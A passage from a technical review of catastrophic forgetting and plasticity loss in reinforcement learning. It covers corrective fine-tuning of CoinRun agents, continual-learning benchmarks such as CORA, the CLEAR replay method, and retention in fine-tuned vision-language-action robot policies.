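The number of training steps does not determine the damage. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn together, found a notably smaller loss of plasticity than earlier studies, even though its agents trained for more than 10 billion steps. The paper conjectures that the loss was smaller because a separate output layer for each task reduces interference.

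These results make it unlikely that a correction of a few million steps would by itself cause plasticity loss. But the agent has already trained for much longer before the correction begins. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents had played for 200 million steps, and plasticity loss can develop without any deliberate change to the game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the game stays the same but the agent keeps discovering new rooms. Juliani and Ash added soft shrink and perturb or regenerative regularization to ordinary training on this game, and both methods raised the agent's reward over 20 runs.

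*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents that learn from a store of past experience lose the most plasticity very early in training. This may not apply to PPO, because it discards its old data after each round.

An agent whose plasticity is already reduced when a correction begins might also forget more. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that churn (unintended changes in a network's outputs) grows as plasticity declines. They trace this to the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of the gradient overlaps $\nabla z(s)\cdot\nabla z(s')$ for every pair of states. The rank of this matrix falls during training, leaving the network fewer independent ways to change its outputs, so it becomes harder to change the response to a coin without also changing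 the response to a saw. Reducing churn helped preserve plasticity in their experiments, but its effect on forgetting after a narrow correction remains untested.

#### A robot arm with a locked joint

The experiment closest to a single correction concerns exploration. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied PPO agents with continuous actions, such as the forces applied to a robot's joints. The network outputs an average action $\mu(s)$, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. As training succeeds, $\sigma$ usually shrinks and the agent explores less.

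For an action $a = \mu(s) + \sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise, the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to $\mu$ is $\xi/\sigma$, so halving $\sigma$ doubles the gradient's typical size. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the curvature of PPO's objective grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$ as $\sigma$ shrinks, so updates of the same size can overshoot. In measurements on a simulated arm, the growth of the gradient and curvature matched these rates fairly closely.

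In Slippery Ant, researchers took the changing values of $\sigma$ from an agent that used a penalty on large weights and imposed them on ordinary PPO, which then did about as well as the agent with the penalty. They conclude that $\sigma$ can fully explain the benefit of several remedies that seem to work by changing the weights. Reducing the step size as $\sigma$ shrank prevented PPO's collapse but did not make the agent adaptable. Its reward stayed at around 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

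In the test of a single change, a simulated arm learned to reach targets over 5,000 iterations, about 490 million steps. Its first joint was then locked, and training continued for 500 more iterations. Resetting $\sigma$ once to its initial value of 1 worked much better than continuing with any of three levels of exploration bonus. The arm with the reset solved the new task within 100 iterations.

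The reset also helped on a real arm, where the reset policy scored 0.045 on average and the others scored between −0.013 and −0.009. The difference is statistically very clear across the 50 target positions. But the researchers deployed only one trained policy for each method, so the simulation, which used 30 seeds, is stronger evidence for the reset. They do not report how the adapted arms performed with the joint unlocked again, so we can't tell whether the adaptation damaged their original skill.

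The state a trained agent starts in can therefore affect even a single short adaptation. In this case, much of the difficulty disappeared when the agent explored more, without any reset of the network that chose its average action. A tester who sees a fault persist after corrective fine-tuning could try increasing exploration before concluding that the agent's network can no longer learn.

CoinRun agents choose from a list of actions and have no $\sigma$, so the same mathematics does not apply directly. With two actions, the average gradient with respect to their difference in score is $p(1-p)\Delta$, where $p$ is the probability of the better action and $\Delta$ is how much more return it gives than the other. This is $0.25\Delta$ at $p = 0.5$ but only about $0.01\Delta$ at $p = 0.01$, so a confident agent gets a weaker signal, not a stronger one. An agent that almost never turns back for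 a missed coin will therefore learn to do so slowly, even if its network is perfectly plastic.

A larger bonus for varied actions would help the agent find those coins, but it would also cause more accidental deaths at saws during training, so the agent would reach the far end of its levels less often. An engineer could limit these deaths by raising the bonus only on relocated-goal levels and keeping it low on original levels in the same mixture.

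## Learning several Procgen games in turn and retesting the earlier ones

In *CORA*, Powers, Xing and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six Procgen games in turn and regularly tested them on all six, using levels outside the training set. Without a retention method, the agents lost roughly a third of their best score on each earlier game during the first pass through the sequence. With CLEAR, a method that replays stored experience, the average loss was close to zero. Juliani and Ash do not describe a similar retest of their CoinRun agents on levels from earlier rounds.

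Switching games changes the task far more than moving the goal does, but a correction will not necessarily do less damage than learning a new game. In simple models, forgetting is worst when the old and new tasks are moderately similar.

### Six games, five times over

The games are Climber, Dodgeball, Ninja, StarPilot, BigFish and Fruitbot, in that order. Igl and colleagues used the same six games to test ITER. The agent trains for 5 million frames on each game and goes through the full sequence five times. That makes 25 million frames per game and 150 million in total, although the paper's text gives the total as 125 million.

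Training uses 200 levels of each game at the easy setting. The tests draw from every level the game can generate, so the training levels rarely come up and the scores in effect measure performance on unseen levels. Every 250,000 frames, training pauses while the agent plays ten episodes of each game. Powers and colleagues trained 20 agents with each method.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

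Let $r_{i,j}$ be the average return on game $i$ when training on game $j$ ends, and $r_i^{\max}$ the highest average return on game $i$ at any point in the run. If game $i$ came before game $j$, the forgetting caused by game $j$ is

$$F_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j-1} - r_{i,j}}{|r_i^{\max}|}.$$

If game $i$ comes after game $j$, the agent has not trained on it yet, and any improvement is zero-shot forward transfer:

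$$Z_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - r_{i,j-1}}{|r_i^{\max}|}.$$

Powers and colleagues multiply both by 10 and calculate them from the first pass only. Here is an invented example for Ninja, where the agent's best return in the whole run is 5.0.

| After training on | Climber | Dodgeball | Ninja | StarPilot | BigFish | Fruitbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on Ninja | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

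Transfer from Dodgeball is $10 \times (1.5-1.0)/5.0 = 1.0$. Forgetting is $10 \times (4.0-2.5)/5.0 = 3.0$ for StarPilot, 1.0 for BigFish and 0 for Fruitbot. The average of these three is only 1.3, although the agent has lost half the return it had when it finished training on Ninja. Most of that loss happens during training on StarPilot, which leaves less to lose afterward, so the smaller values for BigFish and Fruitbot pull the average down.

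The published summary averages over all pairs of games, so it has the same weakness. The forgetting values for one game add up to its total loss over the pass. Six games form 15 pairs, and five of the games are followed by at least one other, so multiplying the summary by $15/5 = 3$ gives the average total loss for those five games. The third column below uses this conversion, which assumes a plain average over the 15 pairs.

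| Method | Forgetting | Approximate loss per earlier game, as a share of the best return | Forward transfer (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 1.2 | 36% | −0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Online EWC | 1.1 | 33% | −0.1 ± 0.1 |
| EWC | 0.7 | 21% | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Progress & Compress | 0.5 | 15% | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| CLEAR | 0.0 | 0% | −0.1 ± 0.0 |

The standard errors for forgetting all round to 0.0. IMPALA is an actor-critic method with no protection against forgetting, and the other four build on it. Online EWC keeps one running set of importance values instead of a separate set for each game. Progress & Compress learns each game in one network, then distils that network into a second one under an EWC penalty.

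These figures probably understate the losses. Powers and colleagues smooth each score over 20 tests spaced 250,000 frames apart, which covers the whole 5 million frames spent on one game. If they smooth each score using the tests before it, the return reported as final for a newly learned game includes the agent's poor play from when it was still learning.

The agents also had fairly little performance to lose. CLEAR was the best method on every game, but its highest returns were about 1 out of 12.6 in Climber, 2.5 out of 19 in Dodgeball, 4 out of 10 in Ninja and 18 out of 40 in BigFish. A CoinRun agent that completes 95% of its levels is much closer to the maximum, so its losses could be quite different.

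An agent can also have a low forgetting score while failing to learn new games. On a sequence of six Atari games, EWC forgot less than CLEAR (0.3 ± 0.3 against 0.7 ± 0.1). Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021) noted in an earlier version of *CORA* that EWC kept its returns steady on the first Atari games but failed to learn the later ones.

### Partial recovery through a related game

The 2021 version also breaks the Procgen results down by game. Its figures come from five runs per method, with no measure of spread, and it compares each score with the best score at the end of any earlier stage. The figures are therefore not comparable with the table above, but they show how a loss in score developed over time.

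Climber and Ninja are both platform games. For the agents without a retention method, the shortfall from the best return on Climber was 48% after training on Dodgeball, 27% after Ninja and 52% after StarPilot. On Ninja, it was 59% after Fruitbot and only 12% after Climber, the next game in the cycle. Practice at one platform game seems to have brought back much of the agents' ability at the other. This suggests that further training had not completely erased the lost skills, although the agents may have learned something in one game that was useful in both.

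The losses also varied by game. Averaged over all stages, the shortfall was 40% to 48% on each of the first three games, about 1% on StarPilot and BigFish, and negative on Fruitbot, where the agents kept improving.

### How CLEAR mixes old and new experience

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, introduced CLEAR, a method in which the agent stores its observations, actions and rewards, along with its action probabilities and value estimates at the time. Each training batch combines new experience with stored samples, usually in equal parts, though the Atari experiments used 75% new and 25% stored.

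The stored actions came from an older policy, $\mu$, so the method has to correct for the difference from the current policy, $\pi$. It weights each action by $\rho = \min(\bar\rho,\, \pi(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s))$, where $\bar\rho$ is a fixed limit. An action that the current policy would hardly ever choose then has little influence. Three losses apply to both kinds of experience:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\rho \log \pi(a\mid s)\,\big(r + \gamma v' - V(s)\big), \quad L_{\text{value}} = \big(V(s) - v\big)^2, \quad L_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

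Here $v$ and $v'$ are estimates of future reward from the current and next states, based on the recorded rewards and corrected in a similar way. Two cloning losses apply only to stored experience. They keep the policy and the critic close to their recorded outputs:

$$L_{\text{policy-clone}} = \sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\log\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad L_{\text{value-clone}} = \big(V(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s)\big)^2.$$

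The policy-cloning loss is the same KL divergence that Wołczyk and colleagues used for behavioural cloning. The weights are 1 for the policy loss, 0.5 for the value loss, about 0.005 for the entropy loss, 0.01 for policy cloning and 0.005 for value cloning. The cloning weights are so small that these losses constrain the agent only weakly, and much of the protection must come from learning again from the old rewards.

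A test on three tasks in a 3D maze world supports this. The table shows the average reward over all of training, so it reflects both how fast the agent learned and how much it forgot. Each figure comes from three runs.

| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR without the cloning losses | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
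| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR, stored experience only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
| All three tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |

Most of the improvement came from replay, and cloning added a little. Training on all three tasks at once gave the best results, which supports including original levels in corrective fine-tuning. Rolnick and colleagues designed CLEAR for cases where returning to old tasks is impractical or impossible.

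CLEAR also learned a fourth task about equally well wherever the researchers introduced it in the sequence. An agent trained only on stored experience learned the task less well the later it appeared, because the new task made up a smaller share of that experience.

To use CLEAR for a correction, an engineer should change it to store only play from the original levels, as with behavioural cloning. CLEAR normally adds new experience to the store as training proceeds. Early in a CoinRun correction, that would include episodes in which the agent runs past the coin, and the cloning losses would then train it to keep doing so. Rolnick and colleagues expect the cloning to favour better behaviour as improved play fills the store, but a short correction might end before then.

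Replay also works badly when two tasks require different behaviour in the same situation. *Same State, Different Task* shows that methods with a single network and a shared replay store fail when tasks share observations but reward different goals. It proposes sharing the layers that process observations and giving each goal its own output layer.

Moving the coin mostly avoids this conflict, because taking the coin is right on both kinds of level. The exception is an agent without memory that has already passed the coin. To check whether such cases matter, an engineer could train an agent on both kinds of level from the start, as Rolnick and colleagues did with their three tasks. If that agent does well on both, one network can handle both, so a poor score after a correction has some other cause.

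### Storing levels and storing skills

A store of old experience contains particular moments on particular levels, but the engineer wants to keep a more general skill, such as jumping over saws on any level. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes the broader point that the protection such a store gives depends on what it preserves from earlier learning.

The *CORA* results suggest that replaying training levels can also protect performance on unseen ones. CLEAR's stored experience came from 200 levels per game, but its forgetting score of zero was measured on the full range of levels. Powers and colleagues also report that CLEAR generalised well to unseen levels in every game except Dodgeball.

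This result may not be reliable. In the 2021 version, CLEAR overfitted its training levels in both Dodgeball and Fruitbot and did not learn BigFish at all. The later version used 20 runs instead of 5, but other changes may also have contributed to its better results. A loss in one game and a gain in another can also average to zero.

Replay could fail to protect unseen levels because a network can keep its losses on stored images low by memorising its responses to them. This is easier when it replays fewer images. Rolnick and colleagues tested stores of 5 million, 50 million and 450 million frames in a run of 900 million. Only the smallest led to noticeably more forgetting, and they suggest that the agent may have overfitted the limited examples in it.

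The number of levels in the store may matter as much as the number of steps. CoinRun episodes average about 100 steps, so a store of 1 million steps could hold 100 episodes on each of 100 levels, or one episode on each of 10,000. Since Procgen agents may need as many as 10,000 training levels to generalise fully, the second store should better protect performance on unseen levels. Nobody appears to have compared the two. Either would take up about 12 gigabytes uncompressed, at 64 × 64 × 3 bytes per image.

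A store also has to keep old experience for as long as training lasts. CLEAR uses reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform random sample of everything the agent has experienced. *CROSS* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, tests DQN, a method that learns from a replay buffer, with buffers of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps. The agent could learn each reaching task when trained on it alone, but it forgot earlier ones with all three buffer sizes, and only slightly more slowly with the larger ones. Standard DQN buffers discard the oldest steps first, so even the largest would soon have contained nothing from the early tasks.

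### Forgetting and the similarity of tasks

An agent that switches from Ninja to StarPilot sees nearly everything on the screen change and gets no practice at Ninja. When the coin moves, most of the screen looks the same and the agent keeps practising many of its old skills, which should reduce forgetting. But updates made for one situation also more easily affect the agent's behaviour in another that looks similar.

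Linear regression shows how these effects can combine. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) studies a linear model that fits one task after another, and measures forgetting as the model's average error on the tasks it has already trained on. The simplest case has two tasks with one input each, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which have length 1 and an angle $\theta$ between them. The model predicts $w \cdot x$, and some set of weights $w$ fits both tasks. Training on a task changes the weights by the smallest amount needed to fit that task exactly.

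After the first task, the prediction for $x_1$ is perfect. The prediction for $x_2$ is still off by $c\sin\theta$, where $c$ is the remaining error in the weights along the direction in which $x_2$ differs from $x_1$. Correcting it shifts the prediction for $x_1$ by $\cos\theta$ times as much. The squared error on the first task is therefore

$$c^2 \sin^2\theta\,\cos^2\theta.$$

| Angle between the inputs | 0° (identical) | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° (unrelated) |
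|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, with $c = 1$ | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

Learning a new task changes the model's predictions on an old one when the two tasks are related but not identical. If they are identical, the model has nothing left to learn, and if they are unrelated, the new learning does not affect the old prediction.

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) reports a similar pattern in two-layer networks. Each task has a fixed "teacher" network that supplies the right answers, and a "student" network learns from one teacher and then another. When the tasks depended on similar features of the input, forgetting was greatest at intermediate task similarity. The outcome depended in a complex way on how similar the features were and how similarly the teachers combined them into an answer.

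A moved coin seems to fit that description, because the agent needs largely the same features but has to respond to them differently. But the student networks were shallow and learned from supplied answers, whereas a game agent's actions determine which situations it practises. Nobody has measured where relocated-goal levels would fall on that scale of similarity.

The evidence from reinforcement learning does not show the same peak. When Wołczyk and colleagues shifted the robot arm's observations, even the largest shift did not reduce forgetting. In the 2021 *CORA* results, the two platform games seemed to help each other. But these games differ much more than two versions of CoinRun, so this result is weak evidence about the most similar tasks.

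*CORA* also includes 15 small tasks based on NetHack, which are harder to tell apart than Procgen games because they share the same graphics. The agents trained on easier versions and were tested on harder ones, such as a room of 15 by 15 squares instead of 5 by 5. The forgetting score was 0.3 without a retention method and 0.1 with CLEAR. Fifteen tasks form 105 pairs, so the same conversion as before multiplies these scores by 7.5, giving losses of very roughly 20% and 10% of the best return. These losses are smaller than in Procgen, but the agents barely learned some of the later tasks and so had little to forget.

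### Newer benchmarks

The 2022 figures still appear to be the most direct evidence on how well agents keep their scores on unseen levels of earlier Procgen games. The 2025 review *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* lists *CORA* among the field's benchmarking tools, and newer benchmarks mostly address other questions. The Procgen test by Yuan and colleagues is closer to corrective fine-tuning because it stays within one game, but they built it to compare remedies for plasticity loss.

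*A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) provides a series of video-game navigation tasks in which agents learn from recorded human play. The benchmark covers forgetting, adaptation to new tasks and memory use. Because the recordings are fixed, an agent does not choose which parts of a level it practises, so the benchmark could not reproduce what happens when a CoinRun agent stops at an early coin and gets no practice on the rest of the level.

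*CORA*'s software lets users define their own task sequences. A two-task sequence, ordinary CoinRun followed by CoinRun with the coin moved, would provide the missing before-and-after test on held-out original levels. The tester would need to turn off the smoothing and play far more than ten episodes per test, because a fall from 95% to 93% would produce a forgetting score of only about 0.2.

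## Large pretrained robot policies fine-tuned on a narrow task

The agents in *CORA* started with random weights and learned only from a few games. Many robot policies now start from a much larger network already trained on vast collections of images, text and robot recordings. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the can", and outputs the robot's movements.

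In 2026 experiments, some vision-language-action models (VLAs) learned one task after another by reinforcement learning and forgot almost nothing, even without a method for retaining old skills. But the same kind of model forgot heavily when it learned from demonstrations, and a much smaller policy collapsed under reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about which factor preserves the old skills, and none of these experiments corrected a specific wrong habit.

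### A multi-task policy that lost its earlier tasks

An earlier experiment with a smaller pretrained model gave discouraging results. In *Learning to Modulate pre-trained Models in RL*, Schmied, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2023) trained a 40-million-weight network on 50 simulated tasks. Forty were robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and ten came from DMControl, a set of tasks with simulated bodies and simple mechanisms such as a pendulum. The network was a Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given the recent past and a target return. After this training, it succeeded in 60% of attempts at the arm tasks.

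The researchers then trained it on ten new Meta-World tasks in turn, for 100,000 updates each. The table shows its average success on those ten tasks at the end, and how much its success on each had dropped since it finished training on that task.

| Method | Final success | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 9% | 75 |
| EWC | 17% | 78 |
| Equal penalty on every weight change | 10% | 0 |
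| Learning-to-Modulate (L2M) | 65% | 7 |
| L2M with the task identified | 77% | 5 |

Full fine-tuning, EWC and the equal penalty also severely reduced success on the 50 original tasks. The equal penalty's forgetting score of zero covers only the ten new tasks, which the network had hardly learned.

L2M, the researchers' own method, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a layer's weights $W_0$ and trains a small addition to them:

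$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as $W_0$. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

LoRA with a separate adapter for each new task reached 75% success, compared with 83% for full fine-tuning of a separate copy. Schmied and colleagues did not train a single LoRA adapter on the whole sequence. Removing an adapter restores the original network exactly, but an attached adapter can change the output for any input, so freezing the original weights doesn't by itself preserve the old behaviour.

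L2M addresses this by keeping a pool of 30 adapters, each with a learned key. At every step, it averages the network's representation of the last five states and selects the adapter whose key matches best. L2M also has 100 keys trained for the original tasks, and its performance on those tasks stayed close to its level before fine-tuning.

This selection might work badly for a correction, because a CoinRun level with a moved coin can look like an ordinary one whenever no coin is in view, and L2M might then select the old behaviour. Even with ten different robot tasks, giving the network the task's identity raised success from 65% to 77%, which suggests that L2M sometimes selected the wrong adapter.

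### Forgetting and distance from the original policy

The Decision Transformer learned from fixed recordings. Shenfeld and colleagues compared this kind of supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning forgot less, even when both methods did equally well on the new task. They explain this by the link between forgetting and KL divergence, which they measure as

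$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi$ the fine-tuned one, and $x$ an input from the new task $\tau$. An engineer could calculate this during a correction without any data from the old tasks.

#### Even and odd digits

They tested the idea on a small image classifier, first trained on 500 pictures of clothing and 500 handwritten digits. Any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

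Many different policies solve this task perfectly. Suppose that before fine-tuning, given an even digit, the network assigns a probability of 0.18 to each even label and 0.02 to each odd label. The table shows three perfect policies for that digit and their distance from the original policy, measured here as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$.

| Policy after fine-tuning | Distance from the original |
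|---|---|
| All five even labels equally likely | 0.11 |
| 0 or 4, equally likely | 1.02 |
| Always 0 | 1.71 |

For even digits, reinforcement learning rewards every even label, so the model can keep its original preferences among those labels and stop using odd ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the labels in its data. In the experiment, one set of labels always used 0 for even digits and another used 0 or 4, as in the table.

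Across roughly 500 runs per method, the KL divergence predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). The size of the weight changes predicted it much less well, with $R^2$ values from 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with a lower $R^2$ of 0.71.

The researchers also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original policy. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Demonstrations are therefore not harmful in themselves, and an engineer might reduce forgetting by choosing ones close to what the agent already does.

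#### Why on-policy training stays close

On-policy training uses the policy's own actions, so it mostly strengthens behaviour that was already fairly likely. To check that this was why it caused less forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model only on its own correct answers. The model retained old abilities about as well as one whose training also discouraged its wrong answers. A model trained using both right and wrong answers from other sources forgot more, as did one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

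They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^*} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $P^*$ is the set of perfect policies that the model can represent. If the original policy succeeds with probability $p$, then the nearest perfect policy, when the model can represent it, is at a distance of $\log(1/p)$. In the digit example, $p$ is 0.9 and the distance is 0.11.

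The proof covers a single decision and a family of policies with a mathematical property that neural networks do not generally have. It also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the forgetting law, though both directions predicted forgetting well in the digit experiment.

In a game, the measure does not capture how the agent would behave in places it no longer reaches, and kickstarting's penalty in NetHack has the same limitation.

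#### Cans and drawers

For the robot experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in simulation. They placed the can at 100 starting positions in a grid. Supervised fine-tuning used ten successful recordings from each position, all made by another robot model, RT-1. In each round of reinforcement learning, OpenVLA made five new attempts from each position and received a reward only when it succeeded.

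They tested picking up the can at 100 random positions in the same area, and measured forgetting on opening and closing drawers, which the fine-tuning did not include. Reinforcement learning improved success with the can and left success with the drawers nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning also improved success with the can, but made the policy worse at the drawer tasks. They present these results as curves through the best runs from many settings, so the difference does not depend on one badly chosen learning rate.

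The drawers are a useful test of an unpractised skill, but they are the only old robot skill tested. RT-1 may also move the arm in ways that OpenVLA rarely would, which would make the supervised data unusually far from the original policy. The researchers claim the link between KL divergence and forgetting only for language models and toy networks. The robot result is more direct evidence for the advantage of reinforcement learning than for KL divergence as its explanation.

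### Reinforcement learning on a sequence of robot tasks

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, tested retention over longer sequences. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that predicts several actions at a time, and LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. The model trained on each task in turn, with no access to earlier ones. It used a LoRA adapter of rank 32 and an on-policy method called GRPO, which limits policy changes in the same way as PPO but has no critic. GRPO scores each attempt by comparing its return with the average of a group:

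$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's returns.

| Task set | Trained tasks, before and after | Forgetting (points) | Held-out tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 56.9% → 81.2% | 0.3 | 51.5% → 57.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | 55.6% → 93.2% | 1.0 | 19.6% → 25.4% |
| LIBERO long-horizon | 83.0% → 89.8% | −2.4 | 83.4% → 86.6% |

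The last column is the closest of these measurements to a score on held-out original levels. Its values rose in all three sets, with standard errors of about 1 point or less over three runs. The long-horizon result is the most informative about retention because the model initially succeeded on most of the held-out tasks, so its score could have fallen a long way. On LIBERO-Object, it initially failed on four fifths of them. These are averages, so gains on some held-out tasks could offset a loss on another.

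Retention methods mostly made learning harder. With EWC, the final success rate on the trained LIBERO-Spatial tasks was 66.1% instead of 81.2%. With replay of expert demonstrations, it was 80.2%, but success on held-out tasks fell by 2.3 points. Training on all the tasks together reached 85.8% and left held-out success almost unchanged, at 51.2%.

Hu and colleagues also changed the task order, lighting, robot position and model, and forgetting stayed below 2 points. In a sequence of 30 tasks, the model retained most of what it had learned. When they moved the camera for each task, held-out success fell from 47.3% to 46.7%, while training on all tasks together lowered it by 3.6 points.

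#### Supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks

To find out why so little was lost, they removed one ingredient at a time on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Version | Trained tasks, before and after | Forgetting (points) | Held-out tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning and LoRA | 56.9% → 81.2% | 0.3 | 51.5% → 57.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead | 56.9% → 29.9% | 78.7 | 51.5% → 1.1% |
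| Policy with 12 million weights instead | 66.8% → 13.1% | 11.4 | 56.2% → 0.0% |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 56.9% → 7.3% | 40.9 | 51.5% → 0.0% |

Each change destroyed the model's success on held-out tasks. The supervised version still used LoRA, so an adapter did not prevent forgetting when the model learned from demonstrations. The small policy's forgetting score looks moderate only because the policy stopped learning the later tasks and so had little to forget.

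Despite its title, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* also found that supervised fine-tuning alone can cause forgetting. It tested two VLAs, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5. On LIBERO-Object, Pi0 lost 70 points on earlier tasks without a retention method and 61 with EWC. The loss disappeared when each batch also included stored samples from earlier tasks (1,000 per task, about 20% of the original data).

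The resistance in the title appears when little old data is stored. With 2% of the old data, the two VLAs lost about 10 to 20 points, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. An engineer correcting a large policy with demonstrations might therefore need only a small amount of old data, but leaving it out entirely would be risky.

### Unseen objects and scenes

The LIBERO tests show that fine-tuning can preserve success on new tasks, but they do not separate new objects from new surroundings. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested these separately on a task in which OpenVLA picks up an object and puts it in a container. They trained the model with 16 objects, 16 tables and varied positions, then tested it with nine new objects, 16 new containers and five new tables, and with disturbances such as moving the object during an attempt.

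Policies fine-tuned with PPO handled new positions and disturbances much better than those given supervised fine-tuning. They did moderately better with new objects and instructions, and about equally well with new tables and visual noise. The equivalent in *CoinRun* would be an agent that is much better than a supervised fine-tuned one at reaching a coin in a new place, but only about as good with unfamiliar backgrounds.

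Liu and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning OpenVLA, so their result does not measure how much of the original model's ability either one removed. The original model did poorly on their tasks, and they trained it on 140 demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning. They also deliberately made the training more varied than a narrow correction would be. The advantage of reinforcement learning in new situations therefore came from on-policy practice across many positions and objects, and it might shrink if all the practice used one scene.

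*VLA-RFT* (2025) reports a similar advantage after as few as 400 steps of reinforcement learning in a learned simulator, including on new combinations of familiar elements. Where a full simulator is necessary, reinforcement learning is much more resource-intensive than learning from recordings. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to improve this trade-off.

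### Why smaller agents collapsed

On-policy training cannot be the whole explanation for the good VLA results. PPO is on-policy too, yet ordinary fine-tuning cut the NetHack agent's score by almost 90%. The 12-million-weight policy also collapsed under reinforcement learning. (The robot arm that forgot its later stages used SAC, which is not an on-policy method, so it is a less direct comparison.)

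#### Size and breadth of pre-training

Hu and colleagues suggest that size helps because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so an update for a new task would hardly affect the weights' role in old ones. But the typical overlap between two random directions is $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ weights, which is about 0.0003 for 12 million weights and 0.00001 for 7 billion. If updates were random, even the small policy should have kept its performance on old tasks. Real updates are not random, because related tasks use the same features.

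They also measured the overlap more directly. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the new task for weight $d$, and $f_d$ the weight's importance for the old tasks, calculated as in EWC. Their measure is

$$E_F = \frac{\sum_d f_d\, g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2}.$$

This measure is high when the new task pushes hardest on the weights that mattered most before. It averaged 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small policy, which fits the difference in forgetting. But the importance values were divided by the largest one in each network, so a single extreme value in the large model could have made its average look low.

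Larger model size alone did not reduce forgetting during supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions, and all three lost old abilities about as much as they improved on the new task.

The large and small policies in the LIBERO comparison also differed in their pretraining. To isolate its effect, the Pi0 researchers kept the architecture the same and compared three versions: one trained from scratch, one that started from a pretrained vision-language model, and one that was also pretrained on large robot datasets. With about 20% of the old data in replay, none of them forgot much, but the version trained from scratch succeeded in only 66% of attempts on average, compared with 90% and 86% for the other two. With only 10 stored samples per task, all three forgot, but the version pretrained on robot data forgot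 least.

Pre-training also made lost skills easier to recover. Pi0 needed 6% to 11% of the original training steps to regain its best success on a task. A small policy needed 33% to 187%, and in most cases took longer to relearn a task than to learn it the first time. This is good evidence that broad pre-training preserves something useful, although all these results come from imitation learning.

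Pre-training doesn't protect every ability, however. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a vision-language model on robot demonstrations makes it largely lose its original vision and language abilities. A later correction can therefore leave a VLA's robot skills intact even though its earlier robot training has already damaged its other abilities. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) attributes forgetting in VLAs to damage to how the network relates images, language and actions.

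#### Adapters and small updates

LoRA might protect old skills because it restricts weight changes to a few directions, or simply because it keeps the changes small. Hu and colleagues provide a comparison that helps weigh these two explanations. The effective rank in the table is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's weights changed, and the nuclear norm measures the total size of the change.

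| Training | Average effective rank | Nuclear norm | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
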